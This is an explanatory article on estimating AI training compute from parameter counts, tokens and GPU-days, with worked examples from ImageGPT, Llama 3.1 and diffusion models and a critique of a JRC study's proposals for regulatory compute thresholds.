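# Measuring AI training compute by GPU-days and parameter counts

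## What training compute is and how papers report it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers use it to compare models across years and designs, and several governments use it to decide which models fall under special rules. Developers seldom publish this number. Their papers more often give the processor time of the training run, usually in GPU-days, and the number of parameters in the model. Converting either figure into a count of operations requires further facts, which a paper may not supply.

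Judging a model from a published figure takes two steps. The first is to work out how many operations the training run performed, which has a right answer even when outsiders lack the records to find it. The second is to infer the model's capability, meaning what it can do, from the number of operations. That relationship is only a tendency across many models. Governments took an interest in the total number of operations because developers can count it far more easily than they can measure the quality of algorithms or data, and because models with more training compute have tended to perform better. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 OpenAI post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that is better known as *AI and Compute*, made both points years before the first legal thresholds.

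### Parameters, tokens and operations

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process that sets them. The network receives its data in units called tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and pixels or patches of a picture in some image models. For each token, the computer runs a forward pass, combining the token's numerical representation with the parameters layer by layer to produce an output, such as a prediction of the next token. It then runs a backward pass, which uses the error in that output to calculate how each parameter should change. Large training runs repeat this for billions or trillions of tokens.

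A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Authors sometimes write "FLOPs" for either one. *Transformer Math*, a 2023 guide from the open research group EleutherAI, uses it for the speed of a cluster, while other guides use it for totals. Older papers also use the petaFLOP/s-day, which is the amount of computation a machine performs in one day at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

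FLOP counts can also differ by a factor of two, because chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one instruction, which can be counted as one FLOP or two. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts two in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the fullest public account of the methods. Chip datasheets do the same. Some measuring software counts one, and *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) describes this as the usual practice.

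### The architecture-based estimate

Nearly all the arithmetic in a forward pass is matrix multiplication. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two FLOP per parameter.

The backward pass has two jobs at every layer. It calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which the update needs, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs for its own calculation. Each job is a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one and costs another two FLOP per parameter. The backward pass therefore costs about four, and the whole cycle six:

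C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens processed, counting a token again each time the run repeats it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave an early statement of the rule for transformers, the design behind most current language models. Marius Hobbhahn profiled 13 image networks on a single GPU and, after correcting for errors in the profiling software, found a ratio of backward to forward operations close to 2:1, which supports the split between the passes.

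The formula assumes that the computer uses every parameter exactly once per token. Embedding tables, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, break this assumption slightly, because the computer looks up a row and multiplies nothing. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N for their estimate. The original 2017 transformer, for example, has 213 million parameters, and its developers trained it on about 7.5 billion tokens. Six times parameters times tokens gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, while Epoch AI got 7.0 × 10^18 by adding up the operations layer by layer. Most of the gap comes from 62 million embedding parameters, and without them the formula gives 6.8 × 10^18. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, break the assumption far more.

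The formula also omits part of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to the others in the same passage. Comparing tokens involves no parameters, and the computation required grows with the length of the passage. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* written at Google DeepMind, gives the ratio of this computation to all the rest as T/8D, where T is the passage length in tokens and D, in this expression only, is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). At a width of about 8,000, the comparisons add about 6% for passages of 4,000 tokens and equal all the other computation at around 64,000 tokens.

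Saving memory can also raise the real count. Developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them for the backward pass. EleutherAI says this adds no more than one forward pass, which would raise the factor from six to at most eight.

### The hardware-based estimate

An outsider who knows the chips and the training time can approach the same total from the other side:

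C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Peak FLOP/s is the highest speed on the chip's datasheet for a given number format (the number of bits that store each value). Utilisation is the share of that peak that the run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and few workloads divide evenly across all of a chip's circuits.

Papers often omit utilisation, so anyone estimating compute has to assume a value. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs in *AI and Compute*. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), which covers more than 120 models, often assumed 10%. For identical chips and training times, assuming 33% gives a total more than three times as large as assuming 10%. Hobbhahn's single-GPU measurements mostly fell between 30% and 75%. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of its current model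 database, gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs.

Epoch AI's standard worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI project that trained a language-model architecture to predict the pixels of images. OpenAI's *Image GPT* puts the training of iGPT-L, a version with 1.4 billion parameters, at "roughly 2500 V100-days". The V100 is an NVIDIA GPU, and 2,500 V100-days could mean 100 of them running for 25 days or any other combination with the same product. The datasheet from NVIDIA (2019) lists a peak of 125 TFLOP/s, or 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, for the chip's tensor cores, which are circuits for fast 16-bit matrix arithmetic. The estimate then runs as follows:

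2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The utilisation of 0.3 is an assumption. The total would be 5.4 × 10^21 at 0.2 and 1.35 × 10^22 at 0.5, so it varies by a factor of 2.5 across this plausible range.

The number format is also an assumption, and it affects the estimate more. OpenAI did not state the format, so Epoch AI chose 16-bit because a large company training a large model in 2020 had good reason to use the fastest setting. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the same chip peaks at 15.7 TFLOP/s, about an eighth of the 16-bit speed.

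| Assumed peak speed of the V100 | Utilisation 0.2 | Utilisation 0.3 | Utilisation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 TFLOP/s (16-bit, tensor cores) | 5.4 × 10^21 | 8.1 × 10^21 | 1.35 × 10^22 |
| 15.7 TFLOP/s (32-bit) | 6.8 × 10^20 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^21 |

*Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, the project's paper, gives enough detail to check these totals against the architecture-based formula. It lists 1,362 million parameters for iGPT-L and one million training steps of 128 images each. Chen, Radford and colleagues trained the network at two resolutions, with either 1,024 pixels per image (32 × 32) or 2,304 (48 × 48), and treated each pixel as one token. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens is 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP at the lower resolution and 2.4 × 10^21 at the higher. Epoch AI's figure is between three and eight times larger. Attention is too small to explain the difference,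 since by the textbook's ratio it would add less than a fifth even at the higher resolution.

If both the 2,500 V100-days and the formula are right for a single run, the chips achieved only 4% or 9% of their 16-bit peak, depending on the resolution. With 32-bit arithmetic, the same figures imply a utilisation of 32% or 71%. Since 32% is an ordinary value, 32-bit arithmetic is a reasonable guess for the lower resolution, but there are other possible explanations. Chen and colleagues tried a series of learning rates (the learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters), and the V100-days may cover several of those runs. Their paper also mentions 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips, so some of the computation may have run on TPUs. The published record doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does suggest that 8.1 × 10^21 is too high for one run of iGPT-L.

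Because of gaps this large, Epoch AI prefers to count operations wherever the architecture and the data are public. Its database gives each entry a 90% confidence range, which is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". An estimate normally stays "confident" if only the utilisation rate is unstated, but an unstated number format can move it to "likely". Epoch AI's example is MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers reported one week of training on one V100 but did not state the number format or whether they used tensor cores, which leaves the total uncertain by a factor of four.

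### What GPU-days and parameter counts leave out

*AI and Compute* made these methods familiar. Amodei and Hernandez counted operations directly when a paper described its architecture fully, used GPU time when it did not, and calculated both where they could as a check. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the current wave of deep learning, counting operations gave 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and GPU time gave 5.0 × 10^17. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, which was precise enough to show that the training compute of prominent models had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018.

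AlexNet also shows why GPU-days mean little without the name of the chip. Training it took two GTX 580 GPUs five to six days, or about 11 GPU-days. A GTX 580 peaks at 1.58 TFLOP/s. Eleven days on a V100, at the same utilisation of its 16-bit peak, would amount to 79 times as many operations. Epoch AI compares GPU-days to "travel-days", which don't give a distance unless one knows whether the traveller went on foot, on horseback or by car. Naming the chip, as in "V100-days", identifies the hardware but still leaves out the number format and the utilisation.

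A year after OpenAI's post, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recommended in *Green AI* that researchers report the total number of floating-point operations alongside their results as a measure of effort. They were concerned about the cost and carbon footprint of research, and wanted a measure that stays the same across laboratories and machines. Elapsed time varies with the hardware, the number of processor cores and whatever else the machine is running. The number of parameters does not depend on hardware, but networks with similar parameter counts often perform different amounts of work.

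A network with more parameters does not always need more compute. AlexNet has more parameters than ResNet, a later and more accurate image classifier, but needs far fewer operations to process an image because it uses its parameters less often. Both networks slide small filters across the image and apply the same parameters at every position. For example, a layer with 16 filters of 5 × 5 × 5 numbers has 2,000 parameters. If its output is a grid of 200 × 200 positions, it uses each parameter 40,000 times per image and needs 160 million operations, while counting two operations per parameter would give only 4,000. Epoch AI therefore recommends counting two operations per connection when parts of a network share parameters.

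*On the Opportunities of Green Computing* (2023) observes that model size also does not reflect the volume of training data or the number of training iterations. For example, the two versions of ImageGPT's iGPT-L both have 1,362 million parameters and trained for the same number of steps. The higher-resolution version processed 2.25 times as many tokens, so it used 2.25 times as much training compute, not counting attention.

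Even with a complete set of inputs, the total depends on which runs are counted. Schwartz and colleagues want researchers to report the computation for every experiment behind a result, including the trial runs used to tune a model's settings. Epoch AI counts the training of the final model and any pretrained model it builds on, but excludes trial runs, partly because developers seldom report them. A GPU-day figure in a paper may follow either practice, and the paper may not specify which.

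### From operations to capability

The best evidence for the second link comes from studies that vary compute within one family of models. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next token. Given enough data and a well-chosen model size, the loss fell as a power of training compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by roughly 11%. The trend was smooth enough to use for forecasting, but it describes only prediction error in one kind of model, and each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a smaller absolute amount.

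The relation between compute and performance is much weaker across different designs. *Green AI* gives an early example in which ResNeXt used almost 35% more operations to process an image than its predecessor, ResNet, and improved accuracy by half a percentage point. The ImageGPT project provides a starker example. OpenAI noted that MoCo, a method that uses networks designed for images, could reach similar performance in roughly 70 V100-days, compared with 2,500 for iGPT-L. OpenAI had deliberately given iGPT-L no built-in knowledge of how pictures are arranged, and extra computation made up for this. Assuming both methods used the chips about equally well, their training compute differed by more than a factor of ten.

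When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes works backward from a model's benchmark scores to its training compute. It fits curves to the scores of models whose training compute it knows, then uses them to find the compute that matches the undisclosed model's scores. The estimate depends on the developer's methods being about as efficient as those behind the comparison models. Epoch AI labels these estimates so that researchers can exclude them from studies of how compute relates to performance, where using them would be circular.

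## Llama 3.1 405B: a model whose figures agree

The usual figures work best for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It is a dense transformer, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, and Meta published almost everything that either kind of estimate needs. The technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens and a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The architecture-based formula produces the same total:

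6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

### Attention and long texts

This formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens that attention requires. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), includes them and gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more. Meta trained the model mostly on passages of 8,192 tokens. Near the end of training, it lengthened them in six stages to about 131,000 tokens so that the model could handle long documents. These stages used about 800 billion tokens, or 5% of the total.

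Meta's published dimensions are enough to check the JRC figure. The model has 126 layers and represents each token with 16,384 numbers. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, which on average make up half the passage. Attention therefore adds about 4% to the computation per token in the shorter passages, which contain 95% of the tokens, and 67% in the longest ones, which contain the other 5%. The longest passages account for nearly half of the added computation. Weighting the two percentages by these token shares gives a total of 4.07 × 10^25 operations.

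Other conventions would give slightly different answers. Erben and colleagues counted all the long-text training at the full length, but Meta increased the length gradually, so their figure may be a little high. Some counts include every pair of tokens, including those the model ignores. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions give 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one passage of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% above the simple formula instead of 4%. Each of these choices would change the JRC total by less than 10%.

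### The estimate from H100-hours

The hardware-based estimate starts from the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta reports for the 405B model on its model card, a fact sheet that accompanies the model. The card's total of 39.3 million also covers two smaller models, so using it would inflate the estimate by 27%. The H100 is an NVIDIA GPU with a peak of 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the format Meta uses for its utilisation figures. If the chips had run at that peak for every hour, they would have performed 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP.

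Meta reports a utilisation of 43% on 8,192 GPUs, 41% on 16,384 GPUs, and 38% on 16,384 GPUs when training on the longest passages. The table shows the resulting totals and those for the 20% to 60% range that Erben and colleagues consider typical of language models.

| Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio to the formula's 3.79 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 × 10^25 | 0.58 |
| 38% | 4.2 × 10^25 | 1.10 |
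| 41% | 4.5 × 10^25 | 1.19 |
| 43% | 4.7 × 10^25 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.74 |

With the reported utilisation, the hardware-based estimate is 10–25% above the formula's and 3–16% above the JRC's fuller count. Downtime probably explains part of the gap. Meta achieved an "effective training time" of over 90%, so up to 10% of the elapsed time was lost. If the H100-hours include that time and the loss was the full 10%, a utilisation of 41% during training falls to 37% overall, and the estimate becomes 4.05 × 10^25 FLOP.

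That near-perfect match may be partly luck. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures reduced this run's utilisation by only about 1%. The H100-hours may also cover work outside the main run. For example, Meta branched off a specialist coding model and trained it on another trillion tokens. If that model had 405 billion parameters, this training took 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6% of the main run's compute.

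### When the utilisation is unknown

If Meta had withheld its utilisation, an outsider assuming 20% to 60% could have said only that training took between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This threefold uncertainty would not matter for a legal threshold at 10^25 or 10^26, since the whole range lies between the two. It could matter for a model nearer to a threshold, and Meta's smaller models provide an example.

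The same model card lists 7.0 million H100-hours for the 70-billion-parameter version and 1.46 million for the 8-billion one. It also lists more than 15 trillion tokens of training data. At 15 trillion tokens each, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the larger model and 7.2 × 10^23 for the smaller. Those totals imply that the chips achieved only 25% of their peak on the larger model and 14% on the smaller. Counting attention would raise these percentages by a few points at most.

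Applying the largest model's 41% utilisation to the smaller models would therefore overestimate the compute of the 70B model by a factor of 1.6 and that of the 8B model by a factor of three. The estimate for the 70B model would be 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold of 10^25, whereas the formula gives a figure well below it. The smaller models may have used the chips less efficiently, or their H100-hours may include additional runs. In either case, one model's utilisation cannot safely be assumed for another, even when the developer, chip and model generation are the same.

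### What lowers utilisation

A chip can sit idle while it waits for data from memory or for the results of other calculations. Large models are trained on thousands of chips, and coordinating them takes additional time.

Meta divided the work in several ways at once. Eight GPUs in one server shared each large matrix and exchanged partial results. The layers were spread along a line of 16 such groups, and each group passed its output to the next. At the start of a batch, the later groups have nothing to do until the first results reach them, and at the end the early groups run out of work. Engineers call this idle time a pipeline bubble. Its ratio to working time is

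(P − 1) / (V × M)

where P is the number of groups in the line, V is the number of separate blocks of layers that each group holds, and M is the number of pieces into which the batch is cut. More pieces keep the line full for longer. When Meta doubled the number of GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384, it kept the overall batch at 16 million tokens, so each copy of the model received 16 passages at a time instead of 32. Meta attributes the fall in utilisation from 43% to 41% to these smaller batches.

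All the GPUs must also finish a step before the next can begin, so one slow chip can delay thousands of others. A failed chip can force the whole job to restart. Over 54 days, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and Meta traced roughly 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Midday heat also changed the chips' speed, and throughput varied by 1–2% over the day.

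### Model utilisation and hardware utilisation

Developers report utilisation in two ways, and confusing them can change an estimate by a third. Model utilisation counts only the operations the model's mathematics requires, while hardware utilisation counts everything the chips execute, including repeated work. Most of the repetition comes from recalculating the forward pass to save memory, which *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) calls activation recomputation. Repeating the entire pass raises the formula's factor from six to eight, so a model utilisation of 41% would correspond to a hardware utilisation of about 55%.

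The distinction between model and hardware utilisation goes back to the 2022 paper on PaLM, a Google language model. NVIDIA's *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) adopted similar definitions and showed that the gap can be small. Its method repeats only selected calculations, and a model with one trillion parameters reached a model utilisation of 56.3% and a hardware utilisation of 57.0%. Meta avoided recomputation on passages of 8,192 tokens, so the two measures should be nearly equal for most of Llama's training. For a run with heavy recomputation, anyone estimating training compute has to decide whether to count the operations the model needed or those the chips performed.

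### The comparison of 23 models

In the JRC study, Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to compare the two estimates for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to make both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A regression of one on the other had an R² of 0.897, meaning that one estimate accounted for about 90% of the variation in the other. In an earlier check of a few models, Epoch AI had found that the estimates differed by no more than a factor of 1.7.

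An average gap of 1.4 times matters little for rules that work in powers of ten, but the standard deviation implies that some gaps are much larger. Erben and colleagues treat 1.4 as the higher estimate divided by the lower, so the ratio can never fall below 1. If all 23 ratios had been between 1 and 2, with an average of 1.4, their standard deviation could not have exceeded about 0.5. At least one pair must therefore differ by more than a factor of two, although the study states elsewhere that the methods agree to within that factor. The R² adds little reassurance, because errors of two or three times hardly affect it if the models range from small experiments to the largest commercial systems.

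The sample also excludes the hardest cases, because it includes only models whose developers disclosed the architecture, data, chips and training time. Developers who publish all this probably keep better records than the rest. The result therefore shows how well the methods agree when the information is good, but doesn't give an error rate for models whose developers disclose only GPU-days or a parameter count.

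Agreement can also be partly circular. Developers usually calculate model utilisation by working out from the architecture how many operations a training step needs, then dividing by the step's duration, the number of GPUs and their peak speed. NVIDIA's instructions for Llama use this formula. Multiplying that utilisation by the number of GPUs, their peak speed and the training time just recovers the architecture-based count. The comparison then tests only whether the reported hours fit the number of training steps. It can reveal downtime or undisclosed runs, but a mistake in the number of operations per step would appear in both estimates. Using an assumed utilisation avoids the circularity but makes the estimate much less precise.

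### Whether to average the two estimates

Unlike Epoch AI, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method, at least for regulation. A regulator could obtain utilisation logs from the developer, and the method works for any training technique and doesn't expose the model's design. They still propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) with the legal threshold.

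According to the study, averaging reduces the typical difference from 1.4 to about 1.18. The second number is the square root of 1.4, which is the distance from the mean to each estimate wherever the true value lies. The study then rounds 18% up to 20% and treats it as a margin of measurement error, within which developers could leave minor training operations out of their detailed records. The comparison of 23 models does not support this use, because the true totals are unknown.

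Averaging the two estimates helps when they err in opposite directions, but it can mislead when only one is wrong. The table shows the averages for Llama and for iGPT-L, the image model whose estimates disagreed in the previous section.

| Model | Formula | Hardware-based estimate | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, at 41% utilisation | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
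| Llama 3.1 70B, at a borrowed 41% | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| iGPT-L, lower resolution | 1.1 × 10^21 | 8.1 × 10^21 | 3.0 × 10^21 |

For the 405B model, the mean of the two estimates is close to the JRC's detailed count. The formula gives a low figure because it omits attention, and the hardware-based estimate is probably high because the hours include downtime, so the errors partly cancel. For the 70B model, averaging only halves (on a logarithmic scale) an error caused by assuming the wrong utilisation. For iGPT-L, the mean of 3.0 × 10^21 matches neither a plausible single run nor the total implied by the V100-days, and it hides the sevenfold gap between the estimates, which was the useful finding.

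A regulator who relied on the mean could also miss deliberate under-reporting. Erben and colleagues suggest treating the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance if they differ by more than a factor of ten. That limit is far looser than the average difference they found, a factor of 1.4, would justify. Suppose a training run took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer reported one estimate correctly and the other as 3.1 × 10^24. The estimates would differ by slightly less than a factor of ten, and their geometric mean would be 9.6 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. The study's annex contradicts the main text by recommending the harmonic mean, which would lower the result further to 5.6 × 10^24.

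The study does allow regulators to investigate smaller gaps and ask for the inputs behind each estimate. That part of the proposal is worth keeping without the average. If a developer had to explain any gap much larger than 1.4, it would need to identify the downtime, extra runs or miscounted operations that caused the gap, and could then correct the wrong estimate.

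## Image-generation papers: GPU-days and sampling steps

Few developers of image generators publish records as complete as Meta's. Many of these generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture through repeated small corrections. In *Efficient Diffusion Models for Vision*, Ulhag and Akhtar (2022) surveyed the papers on these models and found three common measures of efficiency: sampling steps (or the time taken to produce an image), days of use of V100 or A100 GPUs, and the number of parameters. None of these measures counts operations. Like Schwartz and colleagues, they warn against inferring computation from parameter counts. They add that papers are often unclear about efficiency, even though nearly all report the same measure of image quality.

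The survey's tables show how patchy the reporting is. They list the five best-scoring methods on each of three image collections. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they give no training times and a parameter count for only one of the five methods. A column headed "Steps/time" mixes training steps, sampling steps and seconds per image. For DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model built on a transformer, the table gives seven million training steps at 5.7 seconds each, which would take 462 days. The model's developers had reported 5.7 steps per second, which comes to about 14 days.

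### GPU-days in architecture search

A few years earlier, GPU-days had become a standard way to compare methods in neural architecture search, where a program tries out many network designs and keeps the best. For *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le ran 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. For the follow-up, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2018), Zoph and colleagues ran 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. Part of this 11-fold reduction came from hardware, since the first search ran on NVIDIA's K40 and the second on the faster P100. Zoph and colleagues estimated that the method itself was only about seven times as efficient. They also mislabelled both totals as "GPU-hours", which understates them by a factor of 24.

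Researchers soon listed such totals side by side. In *DARTS* (2019), Liu, Simonyan and Yang listed 3,150 GPU-days for AmoebaNet, which Google researchers had found in a week with 450 K40s, and four GPU-days for their own method, which ran on the GTX 1080 Ti. That chip's 32-bit peak is about 2.6 times the K40's, so at equal utilisation the 790-fold gap in GPU-days is a 300-fold gap in operations. The gap would remain large after any plausible correction for hardware. The figures covered the search but not the final training of the chosen network.

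Comparisons between image generators are often much closer, so the choice of chip and conversion can decide which model looks cheaper.

### Training and sampling

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, describe the standard training procedure. For each training example, the computer does the following:

1. It picks an image from the training data and, at random, one noise level, usually out of 1,000.
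2. It mixes the image with random noise in the proportion set by that level.
3. It runs the network forward once to predict the noise in the mixture.
4. It compares the prediction with the noise it added, and runs the usual backward pass.

The second step uses the formula

x_t = √ᾱ_t × x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

where x_0 is the original image, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest. The formula gives the mixture for any level directly, so the computer doesn't have to work through the lower levels first. A training example therefore costs one forward and one backward pass, or about three forward passes, however many noise levels the designers define.

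To generate an image, the computer starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the computer removes part of it, and the process repeats. Each of these sampling steps needs at least one forward pass. If F is the number of operations in a forward pass, then

training compute = 3 × F × number of training examples

compute per generated image = F × sampling steps × passes per step

Sampling steps, which measure the compute needed to use a model, appear only in the second formula. Ulhag and Akhtar blur the distinction between training and using a model when they write that training and sampling steps normally fall in similar ranges. The number of noise levels used in training can be similar to the number of sampling steps, but models in their tables trained for millions of steps.

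Dhariwal and Nichol published enough figures to use both formulas. They calculated that, when training their model for 256 × 256-pixel images, a V100 at a peak of 120 TFLOP/s could process 17.9 images per second. That implies 6.7 × 10^12 FLOP per training image and about 2.2 × 10^12 per forward pass. The model trained for 1.98 million steps of 256 images, or 507 million images, so training took 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Multiplying this by the 1,000 noise levels would wrongly give 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Generating one image in 250 steps takes 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP, as much as training on 83 images.

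The usual parameter-based formula fails here too, because the model, like AlexNet, reuses many of its 554 million parameters across the image. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^9 FLOP per training image if each image counts as one token, which is 2,000 times too low, and 2.2 × 10^14 if each pixel counts as one, which is 33 times too high.

Dhariwal and Nichol report 916 V100-days for this training run. This almost exactly equals the number of images processed in training divided by the speed of their optimised code, 6.4 images per second, which suggests that they calculated the figure instead of timing the run. Their first, unoptimised code processed 4.4 images per second and would have taken 1,333 V100-days to perform the same operations.

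### Guidance and distillation

Guidance makes an image match the requested label or description more closely. In the most common form, classifier-free guidance, the network makes two predictions at every step, one with the label and one without, and the computer then exaggerates the difference between them. This doubles the number of passes through the network per step, so 250 guided steps take as much compute as 500 unguided ones.

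Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, measured the effect of guidance on a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Guidance cut the model's speed on an A100 from 0.7 to 0.4 images per second, which, given the rounding, is consistent with a doubling of the time per image. It also improved the model's Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 10.56 to 3.60. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. The training compute was 271 V100-days in both cases, so much of the quality a user sees can come from extra computation during use.

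Classifier-free guidance adds almost no training compute, because the network learns to predict without labels from training examples whose labels have been removed. *Exploring Transformer Backbones for Image Diffusion Models* (Chahal, 2022) removed the labels from 10% of examples. An older form of guidance uses a separate image classifier, which also has to be trained. Dhariwal and Nichol spent 46 V100-days training theirs, which added 5% to the 916 V100-days for the diffusion model.

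Distillation can reduce sampling steps while raising training compute. In progressive distillation, a student model learns to do in one step what its teacher does in two, and each further round halves the number of steps again. Each training example needs two forward passes through the teacher as well as the student's forward and backward passes. If the two models are the same size, each example takes compute equivalent to about five forward passes instead of three. The distilled generator may need only four steps where the original needed hundreds, but its total training compute is higher because it includes the teacher's training.

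### Converting between chips

To compare their models with older ones, Dhariwal and Nichol had to convert days on Google's TPU v3 into V100-days. Their main comparison was with BigGAN-deep, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces an image in a single pass. They equated two TPUv3-days with one V100-day but did not specify whether a TPUv3-day meant a day on a whole chip or on one of its two cores.

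The datasheets suggest that Dhariwal and Nichol's ratio of two TPU v3s to one V100 refers to TPU cores. A TPU v3 chip peaks at 123 TFLOP/s and a V100 at 125, so a chip is worth about one V100 and each of its two cores about half. The BigGAN paper, *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), confirms this. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan used 128 TPU cores for 128 × 128-pixel images, and most of their models took one to two days to train. That is 128 to 256 core-days, and halving it gives 64 to 128 V100-days, the range in Dhariwal and Nichol's comparison. Applying their ratio to whole chips would underestimate the computation by half.

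At this resolution, Dhariwal and Nichol report that a version of their diffusion model reached an FID of 5.67 after 63 V100-days, better than BigGAN-deep's 6.02. The table shows how that ranking depends on the assumptions.

| Model and assumption | V100-days |
|---|---|
| Diffusion model, optimised code | 63 |
| Diffusion model, unoptimised code | 125 |
| BigGAN-deep, 128 TPU cores | 64–128 |
| BigGAN-deep, if the 128 had been whole chips | 128–256 |

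The diffusion model falls just below BigGAN-deep's range with the optimised code, but would be near the top of it with the unoptimised code, even though both versions perform the same number of operations. The conversion also assumes that both chips ran at the same share of their peak speed. Dhariwal and Nichol's optimised code reached 38% at this resolution, but they give no utilisation for BigGAN-deep. If its TPUs had achieved only 19%, BigGAN-deep would have used as many operations as a V100 performs in 32 to 64 days at 38%, and the diffusion model would no longer appear to use less compute.

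Rombach and colleagues trained on A100s and counted each A100-day as 2.2 V100-days. They took this factor from a benchmark of a U-Net, the kind of convolutional network inside their models. On the datasheets, the A100 is 2.5 times as fast as the V100 in 16-bit arithmetic (312 against 125 TFLOP/s) and 1.2 times as fast in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (19.5 against 15.7 TFLOP/s).

The 271 V100-days for their guided ImageNet model were therefore converted from about 123 A100-days. At a factor of 2.2, the model took more compute than BigGAN-deep at the same resolution, which Dhariwal and Nichol put at 128 to 256 V100-days. At the 32-bit ratio, the figure would be 153 V100-days, which is inside that range. A measured speed ratio is reasonable for comparing running times, but for estimating operations it is safer to undo the conversion and start from the days on the original chip. At the same utilisation,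 multiplying the converted days by the V100's 16-bit peak gives a total 12% lower than multiplying the original days by the A100's.

Researchers sometimes compare GPU-days on different hardware without converting them. Chahal trained each model for 150 GPU-days on machines with NVIDIA's K80 and noted that Rombach and colleagues had used 1.8 times as many, based on their 271 V100-days. A K80 board contains two GPUs with a combined 32-bit peak of 8.7 TFLOP/s. At equal utilisation, the real gap in operations could be anywhere from about 3-fold to about 50-fold, depending on whether Chahal counted boards or GPUs and which number format applies to the V100-days. A count of operations would have avoided the problem. Chahal's table comparing the two architectures is captioned as including one, but it lists only parameters.

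### Similar sizes, different speeds

Rombach and colleagues reduced the compute that diffusion needs by compressing each image first. A separate network called an autoencoder turns a 256 × 256-pixel image into a smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion model works on that grid, and the autoencoder turns the result back into pixels. Their compute table includes four models of nearly the same size. The last column below is the number of images per second multiplied by the number of sampling steps.

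| Subject of the images | Parameters | Training (V100-days) | Sampling steps | Images per second (A100) | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 256 million | 18 | 100 | 6.80 | 680 |
| Bedrooms | 274 million | 60 | 200 | 1.07 | 214 |
| Faces (FFHQ) | 274 million | 26 | 200 | 1.07 | 214 |
| Faces (CelebA-HQ) | 274 million | 14.4 | 500 | 0.43 | 215 |

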